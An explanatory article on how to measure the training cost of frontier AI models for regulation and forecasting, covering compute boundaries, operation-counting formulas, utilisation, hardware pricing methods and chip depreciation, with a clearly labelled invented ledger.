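# How to measure the cost of training a frontier AI model, for regulation and for forecasting

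## What it means to cost a model

The training cost of an AI model is the money or computing a developer uses to produce it. Most interest in the figure concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, because they are very expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Legislators have written training cost into law, researchers extrapolate it, and commentators cite it as a sign of who is ahead, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Two people can cost the same model without arithmetic errors and arrive at figures several times apart, because they counted different activities or priced them differently.

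### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training means showing the network examples and adjusting the weights a little each time to reduce its errors. Specialised chips do the arithmetic. The smallest unit of that work is the operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step. A chip-hour is one chip in use, or reserved, for one hour.

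Developers settle many of the decisions by experiment before the large run. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives an unusually full account of this for SmolLM3, a small open model with 3 billion parameters. The team ran more than 100 ablations, experiments in which researchers change one thing, train a model briefly and compare the results. A typical one trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens (word fragments) and occupied eight chips for about a day and a half. The finished model was trained on 11 trillion tokens. In the team's experience, developers can safely rule out a change for a large model if it hurts a small one, but they need a longer test before relying on a change that helps, so some experiments have to be big. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, worked the same way on its reasoning model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), promising results from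 a 30-billion-parameter model gave the team confidence to scale up to 660 billion.

Preparing data also takes staff time and chips. Staff collect text, filter it and remove duplicates, and developers increasingly add synthetic data, which they make by running an existing model and keeping its output. Running a trained model is called inference, whether the output goes to a customer or into a training set. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model is called distillation. DeepSeek counted about 5,000 chip-hours for creating one of R1's training sets, separately from the training.

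Pretraining comes next and is the longest stage. The network works through trillions of tokens over weeks or months, producing a base model with broad knowledge but little polish. Post-training then refines that model using worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of pretraining and 9 days of post-training for a 32-billion-parameter open model on a cluster of 1,024 chips. In the first step of post-training, the team tried four learning rates (the setting that controls how far each correction moves the weights) in parallel, on 256 chips each, for 36 hours, then spent about 12 more hours evaluating and merging the results. Reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one lost to instability.

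The final run is the training, including post-training, that directly produced the released model's weights. Its boundary is a little unclear even in Olmo's tidy record, because the same nine days include training at a learning rate that the team tried and dropped, and that training contributed nothing to those weights.

Some training runs fail. Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3 after 1 trillion tokens because of a problem that had not appeared at small scale. Other runs finish, but the developer decides not to release the model. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, over concerns that its researchers raised during testing. A model shelved that late has already used most of the computing that a released one would.

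Some spending continues after release. Developers combine the model with other software to make a product, watch how it performs and often train it further. The Olmo team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and published the result as version 3.1. At $2 a chip-hour, the extension cost about $226,000, on top of the $2.75 million the team reported for the original 56 days. Whether that counts toward the old model or a new one depends partly on what the developer names the result.

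R&D compute is all the computing used to develop models, including final runs, experiments, failed runs, synthetic data and unreleased models, but not the computing used to serve customers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) examined three companies and found that final runs made up less than half of this spending at each. The most detailed stage-by-stage records come from small open models, however, and the proportions at the frontier could well differ. Leading developers rarely publish their own breakdowns. When Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, broke down OpenAI's 2024 compute spending, it had to combine "training" and "research" because nobody outside the company knew how OpenAI distinguished them.

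### Boundary, price and allocation

Every cost figure depends on which activities are counted. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from late 2024, is the best-known example. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total is $5.576 million. The report states that this covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, but people often leave out that qualification when they repeat the number.

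A narrower boundary makes V3 look much cheaper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned it for about $10,000, which is the cost of 5,000 chip-hours at $2 each. The report adds that the pretraining cost was not reported, but DeepSeek's table gives the pretraining chip-hours in the same row. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) objects that the familiar figure of about $6 million excludes the compute used to train R1, which DeepSeek distilled as part of producing V3. The paper's own, wider boundary includes data preparation, training and testing but not human labour. Full development cost is wider still and covers R&D compute, staff, data and overheads, to the extent that they belong to the model.

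The next step is to price the hardware, which can be done in three ways. Rental cost is chip-hours multiplied by a market price per hour. Amortised cost is the part of the hardware's purchase price that the job used up, plus energy. Acquisition cost is the full purchase price of the cluster. The results can differ enormously. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI published in 2023, had an amortised cost of $40 million and an acquisition cost of $800 million. Both figures cover the same chips, but the amortised figure includes only the value they lost during the job, since the cluster could still be used afterwards. Rental cost has a different weakness, which is that it changes with the market. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that rental prices for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip,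 had risen 40%, and after such a rise an identical run would cost 40% more. Counting operations avoids the pricing question, but it still requires a boundary around what is counted.

Allocation is the last choice, and the easiest to overlook. Much of a developer's work serves several models, and an allocation rule divides its cost among them. Suppose a company spends $100 million on experiments and then releases two models, the first with a final run that cost $80 million and the second with one that cost $20 million. The second model's share of the experiments is $50 million if the company splits them equally, $20 million if it splits them in proportion to the final runs, and nothing if it charges them all to the first model. Casper and colleagues concede that some ambiguity is inevitable, because a company's research never divides neatly into separate projects. Costs must also be allocated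 over time. A company can expense a cost, which charges it to the current period, or capitalise it, which records it as an asset and spreads it over later periods, and a model's apparent cost in any one year depends on which the company does.

### Who uses the figure

Regulators need to know which models or developers to supervise, so laws set thresholds of compute, cost or revenue above which legal duties apply, such as the 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act. For this purpose, the measure has to be available early, ideally before the model is released to the public, and someone other than the developer has to be able to check it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes one way to check, which it calls compute accounting, in which a company that rents out chips estimates how much compute each customer has used. The customer's total is an upper bound on the size of any single job, even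 if the provider doesn't know what the job was.

The measure must also be hard to game, because developers have a reason to stay below a threshold that triggers legal duties. Casper and colleagues point out that machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of computing, while data written by people is expensive but takes none. A developer could shift from one to the other to stay under a limit on computing or spending, whichever applied.

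Forecasters need to worry less about gaming and more about inconsistency. A measure that is wrong by the same factor every year still gives the right growth rate. The growth rate can be wrong if the measure starts counting different things partway through a series, or if developers shift spending between activities it counts and activities it doesn't. According to Epoch AI's analysis of GPT-5, compute fell from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 if only the final training run is counted, but probably rose if experiments are included. Epoch AI based the second judgment on OpenAI's R&D compute spending, which was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

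An analyst studying whether AI companies are racing one another needs to know how much effort a developer is putting in and how much a rival would need to put in to keep up. Denain and Wu note that if most spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer from the leader could replicate the result for a fraction of the original cost. Two developers could therefore carry out similar final training runs after very different amounts of effort. Company-wide totals are sometimes available, but they do not isolate the spending on any one model. For example, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

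### An invented ledger

No frontier developer publishes complete accounts for a single model, so everything in the table below is invented, including the developer. The synthetic data in line B is private, meaning the developer generated it for its own use and has not released it.

| Line | Activity | Operations | Utilisation | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 a chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Final run | 9×10^25 | 35% | 72 million | $144 million |
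| B | Private synthetic data | 1.5×10^25 | 10% | 42 million | $84 million |
| C | Failed full-size run | 3×10^25 | 35% | 24 million | $48 million |
| D | Experiments | 1.2×10^26 | 20% | 169 million | $338 million |
| A to D | R&D compute | 2.55×10^26 | | 307 million | $614 million |
| Staff | | | | | $300 million |
| All lines | | | | | $914 million |

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a job achieves, and it links the operations to the chip-hours:

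chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds)

The invented developer's chips have a peak speed of 989×10^12 operations a second, the figure Denain and Wu use for Nvidia's H800. At 35% utilisation, one chip performs about 1.25×10^18 operations an hour, so the final run's 9×10^25 operations take 72 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $144 million.

The ledger assumes 35% utilisation in pretraining, which is at the top of Denain and Wu's range of 15% to 35% but below the 41% and 43% that Ettinger and colleagues measured on their own runs. It assumes 10% for synthetic data because inference generally uses chips less efficiently than training does. It assumes 20% for experiments because chips sit idle between them, jobs crash and people stop to debug, but the exact number is a guess. The $2 price is a conventional one that both DeepSeek and the Olmo team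 used, and Epoch AI's range for 2024 was $1.50 to $3. Across that range, the final run alone costs $108 million to $216 million.

Because utilisation varies, an item's share of the operations also differs from its share of the rent. The final run accounts for 35% of the operations in the ledger but only 23% of the chip-hours, and hence of the rent, while synthetic data accounts for 6% of the operations and 14% of the rent. Staff are counted only in dollars. With purchased data and overheads set at zero, the full development cost is $914 million, more than six times the rent of the final run. That total already reflects an allocation rule, because it charges every experiment and the whole of the failed run to a single model.

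## Counting the operations in the final run

In the invented ledger, the number of operations in the final run was given as 9×10^25. For a real model, someone has to estimate that number, and there are two standard methods. One multiplies the size of the model by the amount of text it processed. The other uses the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is one of the few very large models for which outsiders can try both.

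### Counting from the architecture

The usual formula for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from following one token through one step of training. In the forward pass, the token goes through the network to produce a prediction. Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication, in which each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so it costs 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass then works out how to correct the weights. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put its cost at about twice that of the forward pass, which adds 4 more. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why it is double: each layer needs one calculation for its weights and another for its inputs, and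 each takes about as much work as the forward pass. Changing the weights adds very little, because developers do it once for a large batch of tokens.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens for the largest Llama 3 model. The formula gives 6 × 405×10^9 × 15.6×10^12 = 3.79×10^25 operations, and Meta's figure is 3.8×10^25.

Llama is a dense model, meaning that it uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks and sends each token through only a few of them, so P has to be the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) and Epoch AI both follow this convention. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the active parameters give 3.3×10^24 operations and the total gives 6.0×10^25,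 18 times as many. The larger number can't be right, because to perform that many operations in the chip-hours DeepSeek used, its chips would have had to run at about four times their peak speed.

D is the number of tokens processed in training, so a text used ten times counts ten times. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over. Using the size of the dataset as D would underestimate this model's compute by a factor of 164.

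6PD undercounts the operations when contexts are long. Attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in the text, takes more work per token as the text gets longer, and 6PD leaves that work out. In Kaplan and colleagues' approximation, the extra work as a fraction of the rest is the context length divided by 12 times the model's width (how many numbers represent a token as it passes between layers). Llama's width is 16,384, so the extra is 4% at the 8,192-token context that Meta used for most of pretraining, and 67% at the final 131,072. An estimate for a model trained mostly on long texts would therefore have to include it. Meta used only about 800 billion tokens to extend the context, so even an extra 67% on all of them would add just 3% to Llama's total.

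The Commission's guidelines restate this condition using the number of parameters instead of the width, which is probably a mistake. Under their wording, a model with a 131,072-token context meets the condition if it has significantly more than 11,000 parameters, as every modern language model does.

Researchers also differ over whether P includes the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers. The choice hardly matters for a giant model, but embeddings make up a larger share of the small models that researchers use to fit scaling laws. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that the exponent relating compute to a model's error ranged from 0.065 to 0.074 depending on the formula for compute. A forecaster who combines two such studies should check that both use the same formula.

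### Counting from the hardware

The alternative formula rearranges the one that gave the ledger's chip-hours:

C = N × L × H × U

with N chips running for L seconds at a peak speed of H operations a second and a utilisation of U. Utilisation falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because developers can't divide the work perfectly evenly. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs. Meta measured 43% on 8,192 of Nvidia's H100 chips, 41% on 16,384, and 38% on the longest texts.

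Meta's training-time table, reproduced on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, puts the 405B model at 30.84 million H100 chip-hours. Multiplying by 3,600 gives N × L in chip-seconds. With a peak speed of 989×10^12 and a utilisation of 41%, the estimate is

30.84×10^6 × 3,600 × 989×10^12 × 0.41 = 4.5×10^25 operations,

which is 19% above the architecture estimate.

Downtime probably explains part of the gap. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and faulty hardware caused most of those. Meta still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. The 41% figure describes the speed only while the job was running, so if the chip-hours include the stoppages, up to a tenth of the operations in the hardware estimate were never performed. Removing a tenth lowers the estimate to 4.05×10^25.

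The architecture estimate may be too low. NVIDIA publishes an operation count for this model that includes attention and is 9% higher than 6PD. (The difference is 9% rather than 4% because NVIDIA's attention term is twice the size of Kaplan and colleagues'.) Using that count would raise the estimate to 4.13×10^25, so the two corrections together are enough to close the gap. How much each contributes is unclear, because Meta does not say which operations its utilisation figure covers. The chip-hours may also include post-training, which the 15.6 trillion tokens do not.

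The two methods are not fully independent, because developers usually calculate utilisation from the architecture. They count the operations the architecture requires and divide by the number the chips could have done at peak speed in the time taken. Putting a developer's published utilisation into the hardware formula therefore gives back the developer's architecture count, apart from downtime and other mismatches. Without a published figure, an outsider has to guess, and for Llama the typical range of 30% to 50% gives estimates from 3.3×10^25 to 5.5×10^25 operations.

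### Precision and recomputation

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. An H100 can do 989×10^12 operations a second in the 16-bit format BF16 and 1,979×10^12 in the 8-bit format FP8. Epoch AI and the Commission both count each operation once, whichever format it uses, so switching to FP8 shortens training without changing the count for a given model and dataset. At the speeds in NVIDIA's benchmark of Llama 3.1 405B on 576 H100s, training on a trillion tokens would take 98 days in BF16 and 62 in FP8. Utilisation fell from 55% to 44% because the peak speed doubled while the actual speed rose by less.

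Anyone using the hardware formula needs to know the number format. Suppose an analyst learned that the 576 chips had run for 62 days but wrongly assumed BF16 at 55% utilisation. They would calculate about 1.7×10^24 operations instead of the correct figure of about 2.6×10^24. Guessing utilisation from similar runs can also give the wrong answer. In the benchmark, NVIDIA reached 55% in BF16 with the same model and type of chip on which Meta got 41%, although NVIDIA used far fewer chips and ran only 50 training steps.

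Recomputation adds operations without changing the result. The backward pass needs intermediate values, called activations, from the forward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so a developer can discard them and calculate them again when needed. Recomputing all of them amounts to another forward pass, which raises the total from 6 operations per parameter per token to about 8. The 6PD formula omits these extra operations, and the Commission lets developers omit them too. A hardware estimate includes them if the utilisation figure covers everything the chips did, and excludes them if it covers only the operations the model strictly required. Two careful estimates of the same run could therefore differ by a third. Recomputation does not explain Llama's gap, because Meta pretrained on 8,192-token texts without it.

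### Why reinforcement learning is hard to count

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, which a program or another model scores, and then trains on the results. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts 8 operations per parameter for each generated token, 2 for writing it and 6 for learning from it. This assumes that the developer trains on every token once. Tokens in discarded answers require only the 2 operations for writing. Some methods also need extra forward passes to calculate how probable the model's answers were. Scoring can add computation too. For Thomson 1, a language model described in *Thomson* (2026), the developer set aside 32 chips throughout reinforcement learning for a model that judged the answers.

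Going from six operations to eight adds a third to the count but can add much more to the chip time. A model writes each answer one token at a time, and for every token the chips fetch the model's weights from memory, so their arithmetic units are idle most of the time. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives timings for two models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. In the main stage of reinforcement learning, generating text took 81% of the time for the smaller model and 87% for the larger, though it accounts for a quarter of the operations under the eight-operation formula. Answers from the larger model averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384, and much of the time was spent waiting for them.

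Running generation on separate chips does not eliminate the waiting. The Olmo 3 team did this, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the training chips still sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for text. The final reinforcement learning runs used 79,537 chip-hours for generation and 35,605 for training.

Denain and Wu allow for this by assuming a lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, but their article gives 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. An analyst who knew a company's chip-hours exactly could get estimates that differ by a factor of 20, depending on whether they used 1% or 20%. Developers can also struggle to estimate utilisation. The *Thomson* paper puts it at 35% for the first stage of reinforcement learning, plus or minus 16.5 percentage points, which implies between 2.0×10^22 and 5.6×10^22 training operations. It also gives 85% for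 continued pretraining, which is so far above the usual range that it may measure how often the chips were busy rather than how much arithmetic they did.

Low utilisation increases the chip-hours a final run takes. In the invented ledger, all 9×10^25 operations were assumed to run at 35% utilisation, which took 72 million chip-hours. If a tenth of those operations were reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation, the run would take about 116 million chip-hours, with reinforcement learning accounting for 44% of the total.

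### Post-training's share of the final run

Until recently, analysts could ignore these difficulties because post-training used so little compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* attributes 5,000 of 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2%, to post-training, though this leaves out the training of R1, whose reasoning ability DeepSeek distilled into V3. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until around September 2024, when developers found ways to make much more reinforcement learning worthwhile. It cites one estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would go from a hundredth of pretraining compute to an equal amount in eight months, so such growth could not last long.

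The 2025 and 2026 figures for post-training's share vary widely and do not all measure the same thing. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model built from scratch, reports about 4,000 chip-hours of post-training out of 250,000. That is 1.6% of the chip-hours but only 0.6% of the operations, because utilisation was 21% in pretraining and about 8% in post-training. Olmo 3's post-training took 9 of the 56 days, or 16% of the elapsed time. Ettinger and colleagues say pretraining still used most of the chip-hours.

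Shares are much higher for some developers who start with somebody else's model. For the two Cantonese models, the main stage of reinforcement learning used 1,697 chip-hours, against 327 for continued pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training combined. That comparison leaves out the original pretraining, which almost certainly used far more than either. Composer 2.5, a coding model that the software company Cursor released in May 2026, builds on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *Model Drop* (2026) reports that 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute went on Cursor's own post-training. Creeta, in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, traces the figure to Cursor's launch graphic and describes the 85% as additional training and reinforcement learning, so it could include some continued pretraining. Even so, the figure suggests that the training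 after the base model can use more compute than training the base model.

None of these figures comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Post-training's share at the frontier has probably risen well above 1% since 2024, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it is nearer 10% or 50%. An outsider who applies 6PD to the pretraining tokens alone could now miss a large part of the operations in the final run.

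### How wrong an outsider can be

Epoch AI, whose database supplies many of the compute figures in circulation, prefers to count operations from the architecture, because hardware estimates usually involve a guess at utilisation. Its 90% confidence intervals extend a factor of 3 in either direction for its best-supported estimates, a factor of 10 for the next group and a factor of 31 for the most speculative. The interval for a best-supported estimate of 10^25 operations therefore runs from about 3×10^24 to 3×10^25. The Commission asks developers, who have their own records, to be accurate within 30%.

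Each missing fact makes an estimate less certain. If utilisation is the only guess, the estimate stays in the best-supported group. If the developer does not report the number format or whether it used the chip's fastest circuits, the result can change by a factor of four, which is why Epoch AI has less confidence in its figure for MedBERT, a small medical model. The estimate for GPT-4 is in the most speculative group because both the number of chips and the length of the run come from second-hand reports.

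When even those are missing, Epoch AI can estimate compute from a model's test scores. It fits curves relating score to compute for models where it knows both, then uses them to find the compute that would normally produce the new model's scores. The estimate would be too high for a developer with unusually good methods. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by comparing models of similar efficiency. It advises researchers not to use these estimates to study how compute affects scores, because the estimates already assume that relationship.

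### What the count leaves out

Even a perfect count of operations would not give the cost of a run, because it leaves out the price of a chip-hour, salaries, and the time chips sit idle.

The count also doesn't reflect improvements that let developers get more from each operation. Meta's new tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, fit 3.94 characters of English into each token instead of 3.17, so developers could train Llama 3 on 24% more text with the same compute. Other improvements are much larger. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance, although the estimate is based on limited data and the saving varies between tests. If a model had used 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for post-training, a model built with the new techniques could match it using 10 units for pretraining and 1 for post-training.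 The final run would shrink from 101 units to 11, and post-training's share would rise from 1% to 9% even though the amount of post-training hadn't changed.

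## Pricing the hardware: rent, depreciation or purchase

Renting the 72 million chip-hours of the ledger's final run costs $144 million at $2 per chip-hour. A developer that already owns the chips uses up about $94 million worth of hardware and electricity on the same run, and buying the whole cluster could cost $1.5 billion. Which figure an analyst should use depends on the question being asked.

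### Three formulas

Rental cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the rental price per chip-hour. This is what an outsider would pay for the same computing. The rent covers electricity, the building, the network and the provider's profit, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate them separately. If the developer rents its chips, rental cost can also be close to what it actually paid. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI owned little computing hardware in 2024, so its cloud spending covered essentially all the computing it used.

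Amortised cost measures the resources that a run uses up. The simplest version spreads a chip's purchase price evenly over the hours it will work, then adds energy:

amortised cost = chip-hours × (purchase price ÷ working hours in the chip's life + energy cost per hour)

Suppose the ledger's developer paid $50,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the server and the network. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) puts the low end of the price range for a single H100 card at $25,000. Cottier and colleagues' usual markups, 1.64 times for the server and 1.23 times for the network, bring that to roughly $50,000. If the chip lasts six years and is busy 80% of the time, it works for about 42,000 hours, so each hour of use costs $1.19.

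Energy adds about 11 cents per chip-hour, assuming electricity at 9 cents a kilowatt-hour. A chip and its share of the server are assumed to have a rated power of 1.3 kilowatts and to draw 75% of that on average. Cooling and power distribution are assumed to add 25% to the average draw. The total is $1.30 per chip-hour, or $94 million for the run.

Acquisition cost measures the capital a company needs to enter the business by buying its own cluster:

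acquisition cost = number of chips × purchase price per chip

This formula needs the length of the run as well as the chip-hours. A 100-day run needs 30,000 chips, which cost $1.5 billion. If the developer spread the same chip-hours over 200 days, it would need only 15,000 chips, which cost $750 million. The rental and amortised costs would be the same for both runs.

### Cottier and colleagues' estimates

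The study by Cottier and colleagues is the main source of public estimates for all three methods. They started with a database of 796 notable machine learning models and kept the 276 that had a compute estimate and came out between October 2015 and the end of 2023. From these they selected the models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at release. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) summarises the first version of the study, which had 45 such models. The 2025 revision has 41. Cottier and colleagues priced the hardware using 142 historical prices, 52 for purchase and 90 for rent.

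Their amortised method has no fixed lifetime. New chips offer more computing per dollar every year, and the method reduces the value of an old chip at the same pace, by 0.14 orders of magnitude (about 28%) a year:

value at start of run = purchase price ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

amortised cost ≈ value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32 + energy

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 × ln 10, the same rate of decline written as a continuous annual fraction. Excluding energy, the ledger's $50,000 chip would cost $1.84 an hour when new, $1.33 after a year and $0.97 after two. The ledger's flat rate of $1.30, which includes energy, matches this formula for a chip about 16 months old.

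By the amortised method, the final training run cost $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023. These were the two most expensive runs that any developer had announced at the time. Estimates based on cloud prices were, on average, about twice as high as the amortised ones. They used the price of a three-year commitment by default, because quotes requested from cloud providers showed that customers could negotiate rents well below the list price.

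The gap between amortised and rental cost is much wider for Gemini. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) includes training costs at cloud rents, using an approach developed with Epoch AI. Visual Capitalist's *Charted* reproduces its figures of $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Gemini Ultra. Gemini is cheaper than GPT-4 by amortised cost but more than twice as expensive by rental cost.

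Google trained Gemini on chips of its own design, called TPUs, which it rents out but has never sold, so they have no purchase price. For the fourth generation of TPU, Cottier and colleagues estimated a manufacturing cost of about $2,200 per chip, excluding design costs. They also estimated a price of about $12,100 for an Nvidia chip of equal performance, including Nvidia's markup. They used the geometric mean of the two figures, about $5,200. An outsider renting the same chips would also pay Google's margin, so whether Gemini was cheap to train depends on whether the question concerns Google's costs or a competitor's.

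The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, 20 times the amortised cost of the training run. Across the sample, acquisition cost was roughly 10 to 100 times amortised cost. On average, AI chips made up 44% of the amortised cost of a run. The rest of the server, including the manufacturer's markup, made up 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%.

The researchers also estimated the cost of developing four models from first experiments to publication: GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. To account for experiments, failed attempts and evaluation, they multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. The evidence for that factor was thin. OPT's developers had put their total at roughly twice the largest run, and the makers of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, had spent about 63% of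 their compute on smaller versions. To calculate staff costs, the researchers used each model's list of contributors and estimated what share of their time the contributors spent on the model and how much they earned, with median pay of $330,000 a year including equity.

Staff made up 29–49% of the development cost, hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%. Amortised hardware for the whole of GPT-4's development came to $90 million. Leaving out equity reduced the range for staff to 19–33%. The highest staff share, Gemini's 49%, is probably the least reliable figure, because Google listed 941 contributors and the researchers had to guess how much each one did. For 428 of the contributors, the researchers assumed a median of about 1% of a full-time job.

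These estimates are rough. For models trained on GPUs, the 90% interval for amortised cost runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central figure, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. Acquisition cost is easier to estimate, with an interval of 0.5 to 2 times the central figure. The researchers could check their results against reported costs for only two models. OPT's developers reported about $2 million, above both the rental estimate of $1.5 million and the amortised estimate of $0.7 million. BLOOM's project budget implied about $1.2 million, between the amortised estimate of $0.8 million and the rental estimate of $2 million. Results from two small models don't establish which method is more accurate at the frontier, but the OPT result suggests that rental estimates are not always too high.

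The growth rate depends much less on the method. Amortised costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9, while rental and acquisition costs both grew by a factor of 2.5. Leaving out models trained on TPUs raised the amortised rate to about 3. Cottier and colleagues extended the 2.4 trend from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 and forecast that the most expensive announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The ends of the 90% interval would give about $560 million and $2.3 billion.

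### Newer estimates

The largest run with a detailed public estimate is probably that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, or $1.99 per chip-hour. It also estimates that the run used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, or 1.26 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour, which is close to the 1.22 in the ledger's energy calculation.

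Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database, using amortised estimates in 2023 dollars. By July 2026, with half a year left in the forecast, the record was in the hundreds of millions, about ten times GPT-4's cost, and no run in the database had reached $1 billion. The database could easily be missing a more expensive run, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts recent growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year, faster than in the original study, although this rate depends on which models and years the analyst includes.

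### How long a chip lasts

The $1.30 rate assumes that the ledger's chips last six years. If they lasted only three, the rate would be $2.49, and owning them would cost more than renting at $2. Cottier and colleagues' formula is less sensitive to how fast chips lose value. When they raised the annual decline in value from 0.14 to 0.30 orders of magnitude, their estimates rose by only 30% on average, because a chip that loses value faster is also worth less when the run begins.

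Companies that own chips face the same choice in their accounts when they depreciate them, spreading the purchase price over an assumed useful life. A longer life means a smaller annual cost and a higher reported profit. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft lengthened the assumed lives of their servers from three or four years to six by 2024, according to theCUBE Research. In 2025 Amazon shortened the life of some servers to five years, while Meta extended most of its own to five and a half, as The Dig notes. Amazon also retired some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. In a filing quoted by Behind the Balance Sheet, Amazon attributed both the shorter life and the early retirements to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI.

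In late 2025, the investor Michael Burry publicly argued that a chip's economic life is about two to three years, partly because Nvidia brings out a new generation every 12 to 18 months. On that basis, large technology companies would understate their depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Fortune (2026) reported a similar argument, that hardware is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers the costs of buying, running and financing it, and that AI chips reach that point well before the five or six years in company accounts. According to the National Law Review, Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years, based on how long they have actually used them.

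The chips themselves clearly last for years. Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google Cloud kept one model of Nvidia chip in service until nine years after its launch and that Microsoft's Azure kept another for eight. At a US research cluster, operators replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of the newer H100s a year. The higher failure rate that people often quote for H100s comes from interruptions to Meta's Llama 3 training, but most of those interruptions did not require a new chip.

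None of this refutes Burry, because his argument is about economic life, and an old chip can work perfectly but be too expensive to run. Rents are better evidence, and so far they support the companies. SemiAnalysis found customers in early 2026 renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) cites data from November 2026 showing that rents for some older chips were still rising. But a shortage was holding rents up, and Duprey notes that Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, could ease it. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) adds that rent is a flow of income, not a price. What a buyer would pay for a chip depends on its future rents, which nobody knows yet.

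Measuring cost as lost value can also understate it during the shortage. Cottier and colleagues base their rate of decline on the cost of buying the same computing power new. At that rate, a chip should be worth 52% of its original price after two years and 38% after three. If the market price of H100s held steady instead, a developer could train a model on them for three months and lose almost nothing in resale value. The run would still have a real cost, because the developer could have rented the chips to someone else.

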